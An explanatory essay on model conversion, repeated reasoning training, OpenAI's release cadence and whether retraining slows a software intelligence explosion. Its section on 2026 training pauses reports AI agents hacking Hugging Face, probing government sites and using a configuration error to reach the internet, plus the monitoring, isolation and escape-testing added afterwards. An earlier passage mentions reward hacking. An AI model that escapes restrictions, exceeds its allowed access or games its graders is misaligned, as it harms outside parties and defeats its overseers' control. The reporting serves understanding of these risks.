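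A new tokeniser leaves most of the weights intact. In the small transformer described earlier, the embedding table holds only about 9 per cent of the parameters. But the usual distillation steps no longer work, because they compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for the same list of tokens at the same position. If the teacher encodes a word as one token and the student encodes it as three, the student's second and third tokens have no direct match. Engineers have to either combine the probabilities over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models, or train without the teacher. Changing the tokeniser could therefore take more work than the embedding table's small share of the parameters suggests.

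### The cost compared with a restart

Chen and colleagues say their 2.3 billion tokens are less than 0.01 per cent of Qwen3's pre-training data, which implies that Qwen3 was pre-trained on at least 23 trillion tokens. The first four rows of the table use that minimum. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the comparison is with the company's next run from scratch, as a guide to what a restart would have used.

| Conversion | Tokens used | Pre-training tokens | Share |
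|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Taylor-Calibrate | 0.7 billion | At least 23 trillion | Under 0.004% |
| Qwen3 models, HALO | 2.3 billion | At least 23 trillion | Under 0.01% |
| Qwen3-4B, OPAL | 3 billion | At least 23 trillion | Under 0.014% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HydraHead | 15 billion | At least 23 trillion | Under 0.07% |
| GLM-5 | 22.8 billion | 28.5 trillion | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 946 billion | 33 trillion, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.9% |

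If conversion ran as fast per token as pre-training, using 2.9 per cent as many tokens would add about three days to a 100-day run, and using 0.08 per cent as many would add about two hours. MiniMax's conversion to sparse attention, described in the previous section, was much longer, at about 15 per cent of the model's earlier training with full attention. None of these developers established the minimum number of tokens needed.

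Token counts understate the compute needed for conversion. Running a teacher of the same size adds two operations per parameter to the usual six for each token. If the student generates the text first, that adds another two. On this basis, OPAL's 3 billion tokens take about as much compute as 4.7 billion tokens of pre-training, or roughly 0.02 per cent of the Qwen3 minimum. Generating text also uses chips less efficiently than reading it, and long texts need more attention compute. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, OPAL would still need far less compute than a restart.

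The shares also leave out the cost of pre-training the original model, which conversion still depends on. DeepSeek's figure also excludes the post-training that followed.

### Why developers still start again

Conversion usually preserves abilities rather than adding them. Both distillation formulas reach their minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so training doesn't push the student to outperform its teacher. Raje and colleagues used the original model as the teacher because they wanted to recover lost abilities, not add new ones. A stronger teacher could raise the student's limit, but the developer of the most capable model doesn't have one.

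Some students beat their teachers on particular tests. HypeNet did better on very long texts because of its new position encoding, and the converted MiMo did better on retrieval, perhaps because its training included similar tasks. These gains are in handling long texts rather than in general ability.

Conversion mainly reduces the memory and computation needed to run a model. With 128,000 tokens of text, OPAL's students need about a quarter of the memory that their teachers use for earlier tokens, and they can generate text about twice as fast when serving many users. According to *GLM-5*, sparse attention cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. These savings on long texts can also lead to better models indirectly, because a developer that converts a model before reasoning training can do more of that training with the same computing power.

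Chen and colleagues write that converted hybrids typically do worse than hybrids trained from scratch, and they value conversion mainly as a way for teams with little compute to test ideas. A small version of their own design, trained from scratch, handled long texts even better than their converted models. Training hybrids isn't easy either. Tan and colleagues note that several developers tried combining linear and full attention, then settled on full or sparse attention instead.

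Developers also tend to change several things at once. Compared with its predecessor, GLM-5 has twice as many parameters, fewer layers, more experts and a different way of storing keys and values. Zhipu pre-trained this larger model from scratch and used conversion only for the last change, to sparse attention. The *GLM-5* paper attributes this choice to the "astronomical" cost of training from scratch.

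DeepSeek trained its next generation from scratch. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a wider residual stream, two new kinds of attention that compress groups of earlier tokens, new routing in the first layers and a different optimiser. The models came in two sizes, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and even the smaller one beat the V3.2 base model on most of DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek changed the data, training method and architecture together, so it is unclear how much of the gain it could have achieved by converting an existing model.

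The earlier conversion was still useful for the fresh run. One of V4's two kinds of attention applies V3.2's selection method to compressed tokens, so DeepSeek had tested that method in a large released model before building it into a new one. The smaller V4 model also started with full attention and switched to sparse attention after its first trillion tokens.

Old weights lose value quickly when compute budgets are growing. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, the rates used earlier. A year-old model took a fifth as much compute as the next run will, and a developer could now match it using a third of that compute. Even a perfect conversion would therefore save at most about 7 per cent of the next run's compute. If the developer has to use the same cluster for another run of the same length, conversion could save up to a third, so it is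 most useful to a developer that is waiting for new hardware.

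## Why reasoning training is repeated on a new base model

A base model pre-trained from random weights has none of what the old model learned in reasoning training, so its developer has to repeat reinforcement learning, though usually with better material. A converted model keeps most of the old weights, and with them much of what the old model learned.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

One widely used form of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each step goes roughly as follows:

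1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A grader gives each solution a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program scores each solution against the others: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It changes the weights so that solutions with a positive Aᵢ become more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ become less likely.
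5. The changed model writes the next set of solutions.

If the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Leaving out refinements that limit the size of each change, step 4 changes the weights by

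Δθ = η × Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log P(yᵢ).

Here θ is the full set of weights, η is the learning rate and yᵢ is solution i. ∇ log P(yᵢ) measures how a small change in each weight would alter the log-probability of that solution, and this effect depends on all the other weights. In a different base model, the weight in the same position has a different function, like the swapped units described earlier, so the same change would have a different and probably useless effect. After thousands of steps, the model's new reasoning ability consists of many such changes spread through its weights, with no separate part that an engineer could move to another model.

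The loop also depends on how good the base model is. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 8 per cent when p is 1 per cent, but 94 per cent when p is 30 per cent. A better base model can therefore learn from many problems from which its predecessor learned almost nothing. In Kantrowitz's April 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman similarly said that better pre-training makes every later step much easier, because the model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes while trying out ideas.

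### Safety training and tests

A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also stored in its weights, so a new base model has to learn it again. The developer can reuse its safety examples, as SK Telecom did, but they may not have the same effect. Reasoning training may also teach a model new unwanted behaviours, such as reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes as finding ways to get high rewards without achieving the intended outcome. A more capable model may find a weakness in a grader that the old model missed.

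Tests of the old model are therefore of little use for judging the new one. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it ran its full set of safety evaluations and had people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. It also added tests of cybersecurity and biology skills and collected feedback from nearly 200 early users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Even after this testing, OpenAI released the model to paying ChatGPT users first, while developers who wanted to build it into their own products had to wait for further cybersecurity safeguards, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reported.

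### Moving reasoning to a new model

Problems become less useful for training faster than the other assets that developers can reuse. When a model solves a problem 99 per cent of the time, eight more attempts have only an 8 per cent chance of teaching it anything.

The old model's solutions can also help train the new one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used such solutions to move reasoning from one set of weights to another. The company first trained a model with reinforcement learning and collected about 600,000 of its reasoning solutions. It then went back to the original base model, fine-tuned it on these and about 200,000 other examples, and did more reinforcement learning. The new version could start by imitating good solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error.

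DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on the same 800,000 examples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The same base model trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0 after more than 10,000 steps. For a small model with a much stronger teacher, imitation took less compute and produced better results. A frontier developer has no stronger teacher, so its new model still needs reinforcement learning to surpass the old one.

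On-policy distillation can be cheaper still. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after fine-tuning on teachers' answers | 55.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation instead | 74.4 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result than training with a grader and used a tenth of the GPU-hours, because a teacher can give feedback on every token, while a grader usually gives one score for the whole solution. But the teachers were again larger than the student, and the GPU-hours don't include training them.

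Some developers train several specialist models and combine their skills in one model. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialists in six fields, including mathematics and programming, and used them to generate training examples for the final model. The final model was slightly weaker than the specialists until further reinforcement learning closed the gap. Xiaomi combined its specialists in MiMo-V2-Flash through on-policy distillation, and reported that this matched their performance with less than a fiftieth of the compute of ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Specialists from the last generation could teach a new base model in the same way, most easily if they share a tokeniser with it.

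The most direct method needs no training at all. The developer works out how post-training changed the old model's weights, then makes the same changes to the new base model:

new finished model = new base + (old finished model − old base).

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this with two versions of Meta's Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. Adding the changes that post-training had made to Llama 3.0 to the base model of Llama 3.1 raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 46.9 percentage points. The resulting model did better than Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1.

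This works only if weights in the same position do the same job in both models. In controlled experiments, Lin and colleagues found that it worked best when the models were linearly connected, meaning that any weighted average of their weights also makes a good model. That is likely if one base model is a further-trained version of the other, and unlikely if they started from different random weights. If the two models' layers have different sizes, the developer can't add the numbers together at all. The Llama result is only weak evidence about reasoning, because following instructions is easier than solving long problems.

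These methods can shorten the second round of reasoning training considerably, but none of them replaces it for a frontier model with new weights.

### How much reasoning training costs

Few developers disclose how much compute they use for reasoning training. The available figures differ by a factor of about twenty, partly because they cover different things:

| Model | Compared with pre-training | What the figure covers |
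|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5% | Chip-hours for all of R1's training after V3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | All post-training |
| Olmo 3 32B | About 12% | Chip-days for the 21-day extension only |
| Grok 4 | Around 100% | Reinforcement learning, from a chart at the launch |

The figure for R1 comes from comparing the 147,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for R1 with the 2.788 million used to train V3. The figure for Olmo 3 comes from the chip counts and durations given earlier.

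SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wrote after OpenAI released o3 in 2025 that developers generally used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. Grok 4's training suggests that this was changing by July that year. After a 100-day pre-training run, repeating reasoning training would take the whole cluster about five more days at R1's share, or about 100 more at Grok 4's.

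Reasoning training also uses chips less efficiently. In pre-training the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. A model writing a solution has to finish each token before starting the next. For every token, the chip reads the active weights from memory but performs only about two operations with each. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes and perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If each weight is two bytes, the chip would have to write about 300 solutions at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Long solutions make this difficult because the keys and values of their earlier tokens fill the memory.

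The time needed to write a single solution also limits how fast reasoning training can go. At 50 tokens per second, a 32,000-token solution takes almost 11 minutes, while a whole step of Beam's pre-training took about three seconds. If every step waited for a solution of that length, 1,000 steps would take more than seven days. Extra chips would let the model write more solutions at once but would hardly speed up the longest. Developers can avoid some of this waiting by updating the weights before the slowest solutions are finished, but some solutions then come from a slightly out-of-date model.

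For this reason, developers don't always choose the largest model they could pre-train. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI used to focus on raw pre-training ability but now weighs it against the cost of running the model during reinforcement learning and for users. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about GPT-5, as described earlier.

Reasoning training is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. A site that generates solutions only has to send back text, and a 32,000-token solution takes up little more than 100 kilobytes. The site also needs regular copies of the updated weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at eight bits each, a link of 400 gigabits per second could send a copy in 20 seconds, which is short compared with the several minutes it takes to generate a single solution.

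### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's releases show how much a developer can do between new base models. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, so it didn't need a new pre-training run. After the very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the company released five versions of GPT-5 before GPT-5.5.

| Release | Date | Evidence about the base model |
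|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | A new, very large base model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Knowledge up to September 2024 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | The same knowledge cut-off as GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Knowledge up to August 2025; improved pre-training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | "A new base", according to Brockman |

There is good evidence that GPT-5.5 has a new base model. Three weeks before the release, Brockman told Kantrowitz that he thought of the coming model, then codenamed Spud, "as a new base, as a new pre-train", and that it drew on about two years of research. Axios confirms that Spud became GPT-5.5. The doubled price per token would also make sense if the new model was larger.

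It is less certain that GPT-5.5 was the first new base model since GPT-4.5. The Next Web calls it the first "fully retrained" one, but doesn't attribute this description to OpenAI. The main reason for doubt is that GPT-5.2 may also have had a new base model. According to Fortune (2025), Aidan Clark, who leads OpenAI's training research, said the company had made improvements across the board, including in pre-training, but declined to give specifics. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-5.2* that the model's knowledge cutoff was 31 August 2025, eleven months later than that of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Brockman later credited much of the improvement in OpenAI's models in December 2025 to "better base models".

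OpenAI could have produced GPT-5.2 by training an existing base model further on newer text. That would explain the later cut-off and the improved pre-training, and would be consistent with The Next Web's claim that nobody had started again from random weights. The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it. GPT-5.2 came out 102 days after its knowledge cut-off, and in that time OpenAI had to finish training on the newest text and do at least the last rounds of post-training and testing. A complete pre-training run would have been hard to fit into that period. But a developer with enough chips can finish a moderately sized run in a few weeks, as Reflection did with Beam, and the run could have started before the newest text was added.

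How much reasoning training OpenAI could have reused depends on which explanation is right. If GPT-5.2's base was a further-trained version of GPT-5's, adding the weight changes from the earlier reasoning training might have given it a useful start. If the base was trained from new random weights, OpenAI would have had to rely on old solutions, distillation and more reinforcement learning. Outsiders have no direct evidence of which methods it used.

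### How stages overlap

The six models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came out over 259 days, an average of about 52 days apart. A full cycle of pre-training, post-training and testing probably takes longer than 52 days. A developer can release models more often than it completes a cycle if it keeps improving one base model while it pre-trains the next.

Suppose pre-training takes 100 days, and post-training and tests take another 90, as in the earlier example of planning a release.

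| Days | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Pre-training | Small experiments |
| 100–190 | Post-training and tests; first release on day 190 | Pre-training starts on day 100 |
| 190–240 | More reasoning training; second release on day 240 | Pre-training ends on day 200 |
| 240–290 | Serving users | Post-training and tests end; release on day 290 |

The releases are 50 days apart. Each base model takes 190 days from start to first release, but a new one is ready every 100 days.

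Overlapping pre-training with reasoning training requires enough chips for both. If either stage alone could keep the whole cluster busy, dividing the cluster would slow both down, and the developer would do no more training in total. Overlap helps when one stage can't use all the chips well. Reasoning training often can't, because it has to wait for the model to finish long solutions. It can also run on smaller sites, and staff can work on different stages at the same time.

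Developers can also prepare for post-training before pre-training ends, by testing their methods on an earlier checkpoint. The press reported in late March 2026 that OpenAI's Spud model had only recently finished pre-training. Axios reported that some Nvidia employees had tested the model for several weeks before its release on 23 April. If both accounts are right, OpenAI had a usable version within a few weeks of finishing the base model.

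OpenAI still had much more work to do on GPT-5.5's base model after that first version. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Brockman called GPT-5.5 "a beginning point". In the earlier interview, he had said that the first release would be an early version and that OpenAI would then do much more of each training step.

The GPT-6 models followed each other even more quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that GPT-6.2 versions of Sol and the larger Astra came out in November. A week is too short for a whole training cycle, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-6.1 Sol before it released GPT-6 Sol. It isn't clear from the version numbers which of these models share a base.

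### The training pauses of 2026

Safety problems can delay reasoning training even when a developer has a finished base model and enough chips. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. Reasoning training for agents depends on running models with this kind of access.

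OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the most serious level in its safety rules. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

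More chips wouldn't have removed this delay, because OpenAI needed the time to isolate its training environments, extend its monitoring and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many jobs involving Astra still had to be moved to more secure systems when OpenAI made the announcement.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. If writing solutions takes up three quarters of the compute in a reasoning run, monitoring them adds about 15 per cent to the total, and a 30-day run on the same chips would take four to five days longer. A larger cluster could make up for that delay. But staff are also expected to pause the activity if the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

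In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

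The pauses may not have stopped pre-training. OpenAI's August announcement refers to reinforcement learning and jobs that run code or use tools, and ordinary pre-training on text involves none of these. Accounts of the September pause are less clear. The Straits Times refers to training in general, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed. If pre-training continued, OpenAI could keep developing its next base model while reinforcement learning on the current one was paused.

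When OpenAI resumed training in October, it barred its frontier models from the internet during training. Tasks that relied on live websites would need stored copies of the pages or a simulated search engine. A developer may therefore have to rebuild some of its test environments, even though such environments are in principle among the easiest things to carry over to a new base model.

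## How retraining time affects the pace of AI improvement

Slow training runs and pauses delay a developer's next model. These delays could matter much more if AI systems took over AI research. Better systems would find better algorithms, which would produce still better systems, and progress might keep speeding up even without more chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that training each new generation would still take months, however fast the previous one could work.

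In a March 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress but wouldn't stop it. His short argument and his spreadsheet model give very different estimates of the delay.

### The cost of one extra doubling

The short argument begins with a world in which training takes no time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress there with one number, r. It is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done so far doubles. Once AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Each doubling of software then takes

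2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer and progress slows down. The dividing line is an r of 1. Above it, the pace of progress doubles after

N = r / (r − 1)

doublings of software. Davidson's best guess for N is about 5, which corresponds to an r of 1.25, but he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

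If models have to be retrained, a developer can double the pace of improvement only by halving the length of the training run as well as the research time. It can shorten the run by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after N + 1 doublings of efficiency.

Suppose each generation takes nine months of research and three months of training, and halving the research time takes N doublings. If N is 5, five doublings cut the research to four and a half months. A sixth cuts the training run to a month and a half, so the whole cycle takes six months instead of twelve. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed to halve the cycle by 20 per cent. If N were 1, the increase would be 100 per cent, so retraining matters most in the most extreme scenarios. But retraining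 can't stop the acceleration in this argument, because if N is finite, so is N + 1.

### The spreadsheet model

In the spreadsheet, a developer has just trained a system that can do all AI research, using 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. Half of the computing power then goes to finding better algorithms, and the other half keeps training the system. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms and E the system's effective training compute, both starting at 1. Each day of further training adds

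A / (2 × 100)

to E. The AI researchers' productivity grows in proportion to E. In the version without retraining, it grows in proportion to A, so a better algorithm helps immediately.

On the first day, training adds only half a per cent to E. After 60 days the algorithms are about four times as efficient, but E is only 1.6, because most of it still comes from the original run. E reaches 2.5 after 100 days and 13 after 200. The note's text gives a 100-fold increase by day 200, but its table and equations give 13-fold.

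Davidson compared the two versions by how long they take to reach infinite capability:

| Doublings before the pace doubles (N) | Without retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. In Davidson's main example, which uses an N of 3, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16. In the row closest to his best guess, the increase is from 8 months to 27.

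Real systems would reach some limit long before infinity, but this hardly affects the comparison. With an N of 3, the same equations imply that a thousandfold gain in productivity takes about eleven months with retraining and about three and a half months without it.

The spreadsheet gives a longer delay than the short argument mainly because it starts with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, while a training run still takes 100 days. In the short argument, developers shorten training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Retraining therefore causes a longer delay if AI takes over research suddenly than if it does so gradually.

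### Whether runs can keep getting shorter

Epoch estimates that frontier developers have so far lengthened their training runs by about 1.4-fold a year, but they would have good reason to shorten them if algorithms started improving much faster. If software doubles every month, the best run length is about 44 days under the formula given earlier, T = 1/g. A developer in Davidson's scenario would probably have started shortening its runs already, so the delay would fall between those in his 30-day and 100-day cases.

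According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the largest runs are harder to shorten.

Whether a more efficient algorithm shortens a training run depends on what it saves. If a model learns as much from half the text, it can finish in half as many steps. If it instead needs half as much arithmetic per token, the number of steps stays the same, and the chips must complete each step twice as fast to halve the training time. Communication between chips may prevent that, and the critical batch size limits how far a developer can use fewer, larger steps instead. Davidson assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips, and says that retraining could otherwise slow progress much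 more.

Runs also shorten slowly compared with the growth in capability. If N is 5, one in every six doublings of efficiency goes to shortening the run. Cutting a 90-day run to less than three days takes five halvings, which require 30 doublings, or a billionfold gain in efficiency. After a 4,000-fold gain, the run would still take more than three weeks.

Eth and Davidson give a faster example, in which a 30-fold gain in efficiency makes a two-month run three times shorter and leaves a tenfold gain for a better model. They argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, runs could eventually take almost no time. But the total wait depends on how much shorter each run is. If every run takes a fraction q of the time of the previous one, and the first takes T days, all of them together take

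T / (1 − q).

If the first training run takes 100 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before, total training time approaches 200 days as the number of runs grows. If each run is only 10 per cent shorter than the last, the total approaches 1,000 days.

Davidson's spreadsheet also leaves out restarts from random weights. It adds new training to the old, but a developer who restarts has to catch up with the old model first. Suppose the developer restarts on day 60, using half the cluster and algorithms that are four times as efficient. The new model has an E of 2 by day 160, but the continuously trained system had passed that by day 100. The researcher Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet that includes such restarts, which Davidson mentions without giving its results. Continuous training would be more realistic if developers could convert their models to each new architecture,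 though most conversions so far have preserved abilities rather than added to them.

### The rest of the development cycle

A new model can't help with research until it has been through post-training and testing as well as pre-training. In the earlier example of overlapping stages, a model took 190 days from the start of pre-training to its first release, and pre-training took 100 of those days. Even instant pre-training would shorten that cycle by only about half.

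Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the whole delay τ between an improvement in AI and the faster research it makes possible. He defines R as the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is greater than 1, small improvements grow from one cycle to the next, whatever the length of the delay. But however much research a developer does, the effects of an improvement can't grow faster than

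ln R / τ.

They can multiply by at most R in each cycle. If R is 1.5, the limit is 2.25-fold a year with a six-month delay and about fivefold with a three-month delay. Burtsev therefore agrees with Davidson that retraining affects the speed of an acceleration but not whether it begins. In his model, an acceleration can also fade as research gets harder. But nobody has measured R, and his six-month delay is an assumption.

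Overlapping training runs doesn't shorten this delay, but some improvements avoid most of it. Better prompts, tools and ways of running a model can help AI researchers without a new training run, and fine-tuning can take much less time than pre-training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised a model's performance in a particular field as much as using five times the training compute would. Davidson's model of retraining leaves these improvements out, and he thinks they could allow very fast progress.

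They may also run out sooner. If the programs that run a model already use half of a chip's peak speed, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out, better programs can at most double it. The paper also describes two processes that are both necessary and whose compute costs add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If two necessary parts of a process initially take equal resources and AI reduces only what the second part needs, overall efficiency can at most double. The paper expects AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, than with architectures. AI may therefore be best at improvements that don't require retraining, while changes that do require it have more potential for further gains.

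### The dispute over compute for experiments

Shorter training runs would be of little use if researchers lacked the chips to find better algorithms. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and OpenAI spent far more on experiments and other development in 2024 than on final training runs. On a fixed cluster, millions of automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few hundred people use now. If experiments take up half the time of a research project and AI can't shorten them, even researchers who thought infinitely fast would only double the pace.

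Past progress doesn't show how serious this problem is, because algorithms have improved while computing power was growing rapidly. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that extra chips may have caused much of the progress credited to researchers. Since some algorithms help only at large scale, each bigger cluster may also have made new discoveries easy to find, which a fixed cluster wouldn't do.

However, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also be informative about large models, as when OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems doing the research could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully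 and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.

Whether more efficient algorithms let a developer run more experiments depends on how large the experiments need to be. If a test on a GPT-3-sized model is enough, every gain in efficiency lets the same cluster run more tests. But suppose each test needs 1 per cent of the compute of the next frontier run, and the developer always uses its whole cluster for 100 days on that run. Each test then takes the equivalent of one day on the whole cluster, so the number of tests the developer can run in a given time stays the same, however good its algorithms become. MiniMax found that hybrid attention looked good in small models but failed in larger ones, which suggests that at least some changes need large tests. A developer that shortened its main runs would also need less compute for these tests.

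Eth and Davidson think r could be between 1 and 4 based on past progress, but they lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. Progress would slow down at the bottom of that range and accelerate at the top, so the range alone doesn't show which will happen. They still consider a software intelligence explosion fairly likely.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and experimental compute can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) call for better evidence. AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, though that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute,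 or both.

### Evidence from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, estimates whether AI's help with research is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on fixed inputs. Its models leave out training time, so they can't show how much retraining would slow things down. The condition is that

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1.

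The return to research plays the same role as r. The paper sets it to 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. It measures AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and puts the last term at 6.5. Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1/6.5).

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the evidence that AI sped up engineering was still inconclusive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, an average gain of 9 per cent per point over the 16 points. This is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Another survey, of technical workers, found gains of 1.4 to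 2 times, which would be at most 4 or 5 per cent per point.

This calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration. If the return to research were 2, at the top of Eth and Davidson's range, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, slightly below Anthropic's figure. The average may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19 per cent. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that two of its authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

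Developers are using more AI in their research, but the amounts they spend on it and the code they produce don't show how much faster models improve. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

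A test by METR comes closer to measuring progress. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants have made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version. The same sum would pay people for a speed-up of about 4 per cent. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest by then, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

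*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents that do R&D to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. A new agent may quickly find many easy improvements and then have few left that it can find, so a burst of progress after its release doesn't necessarily begin a lasting acceleration.

In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. In Davidson's spreadsheet, software progress has already sped up about tenfold when the first retraining begins.
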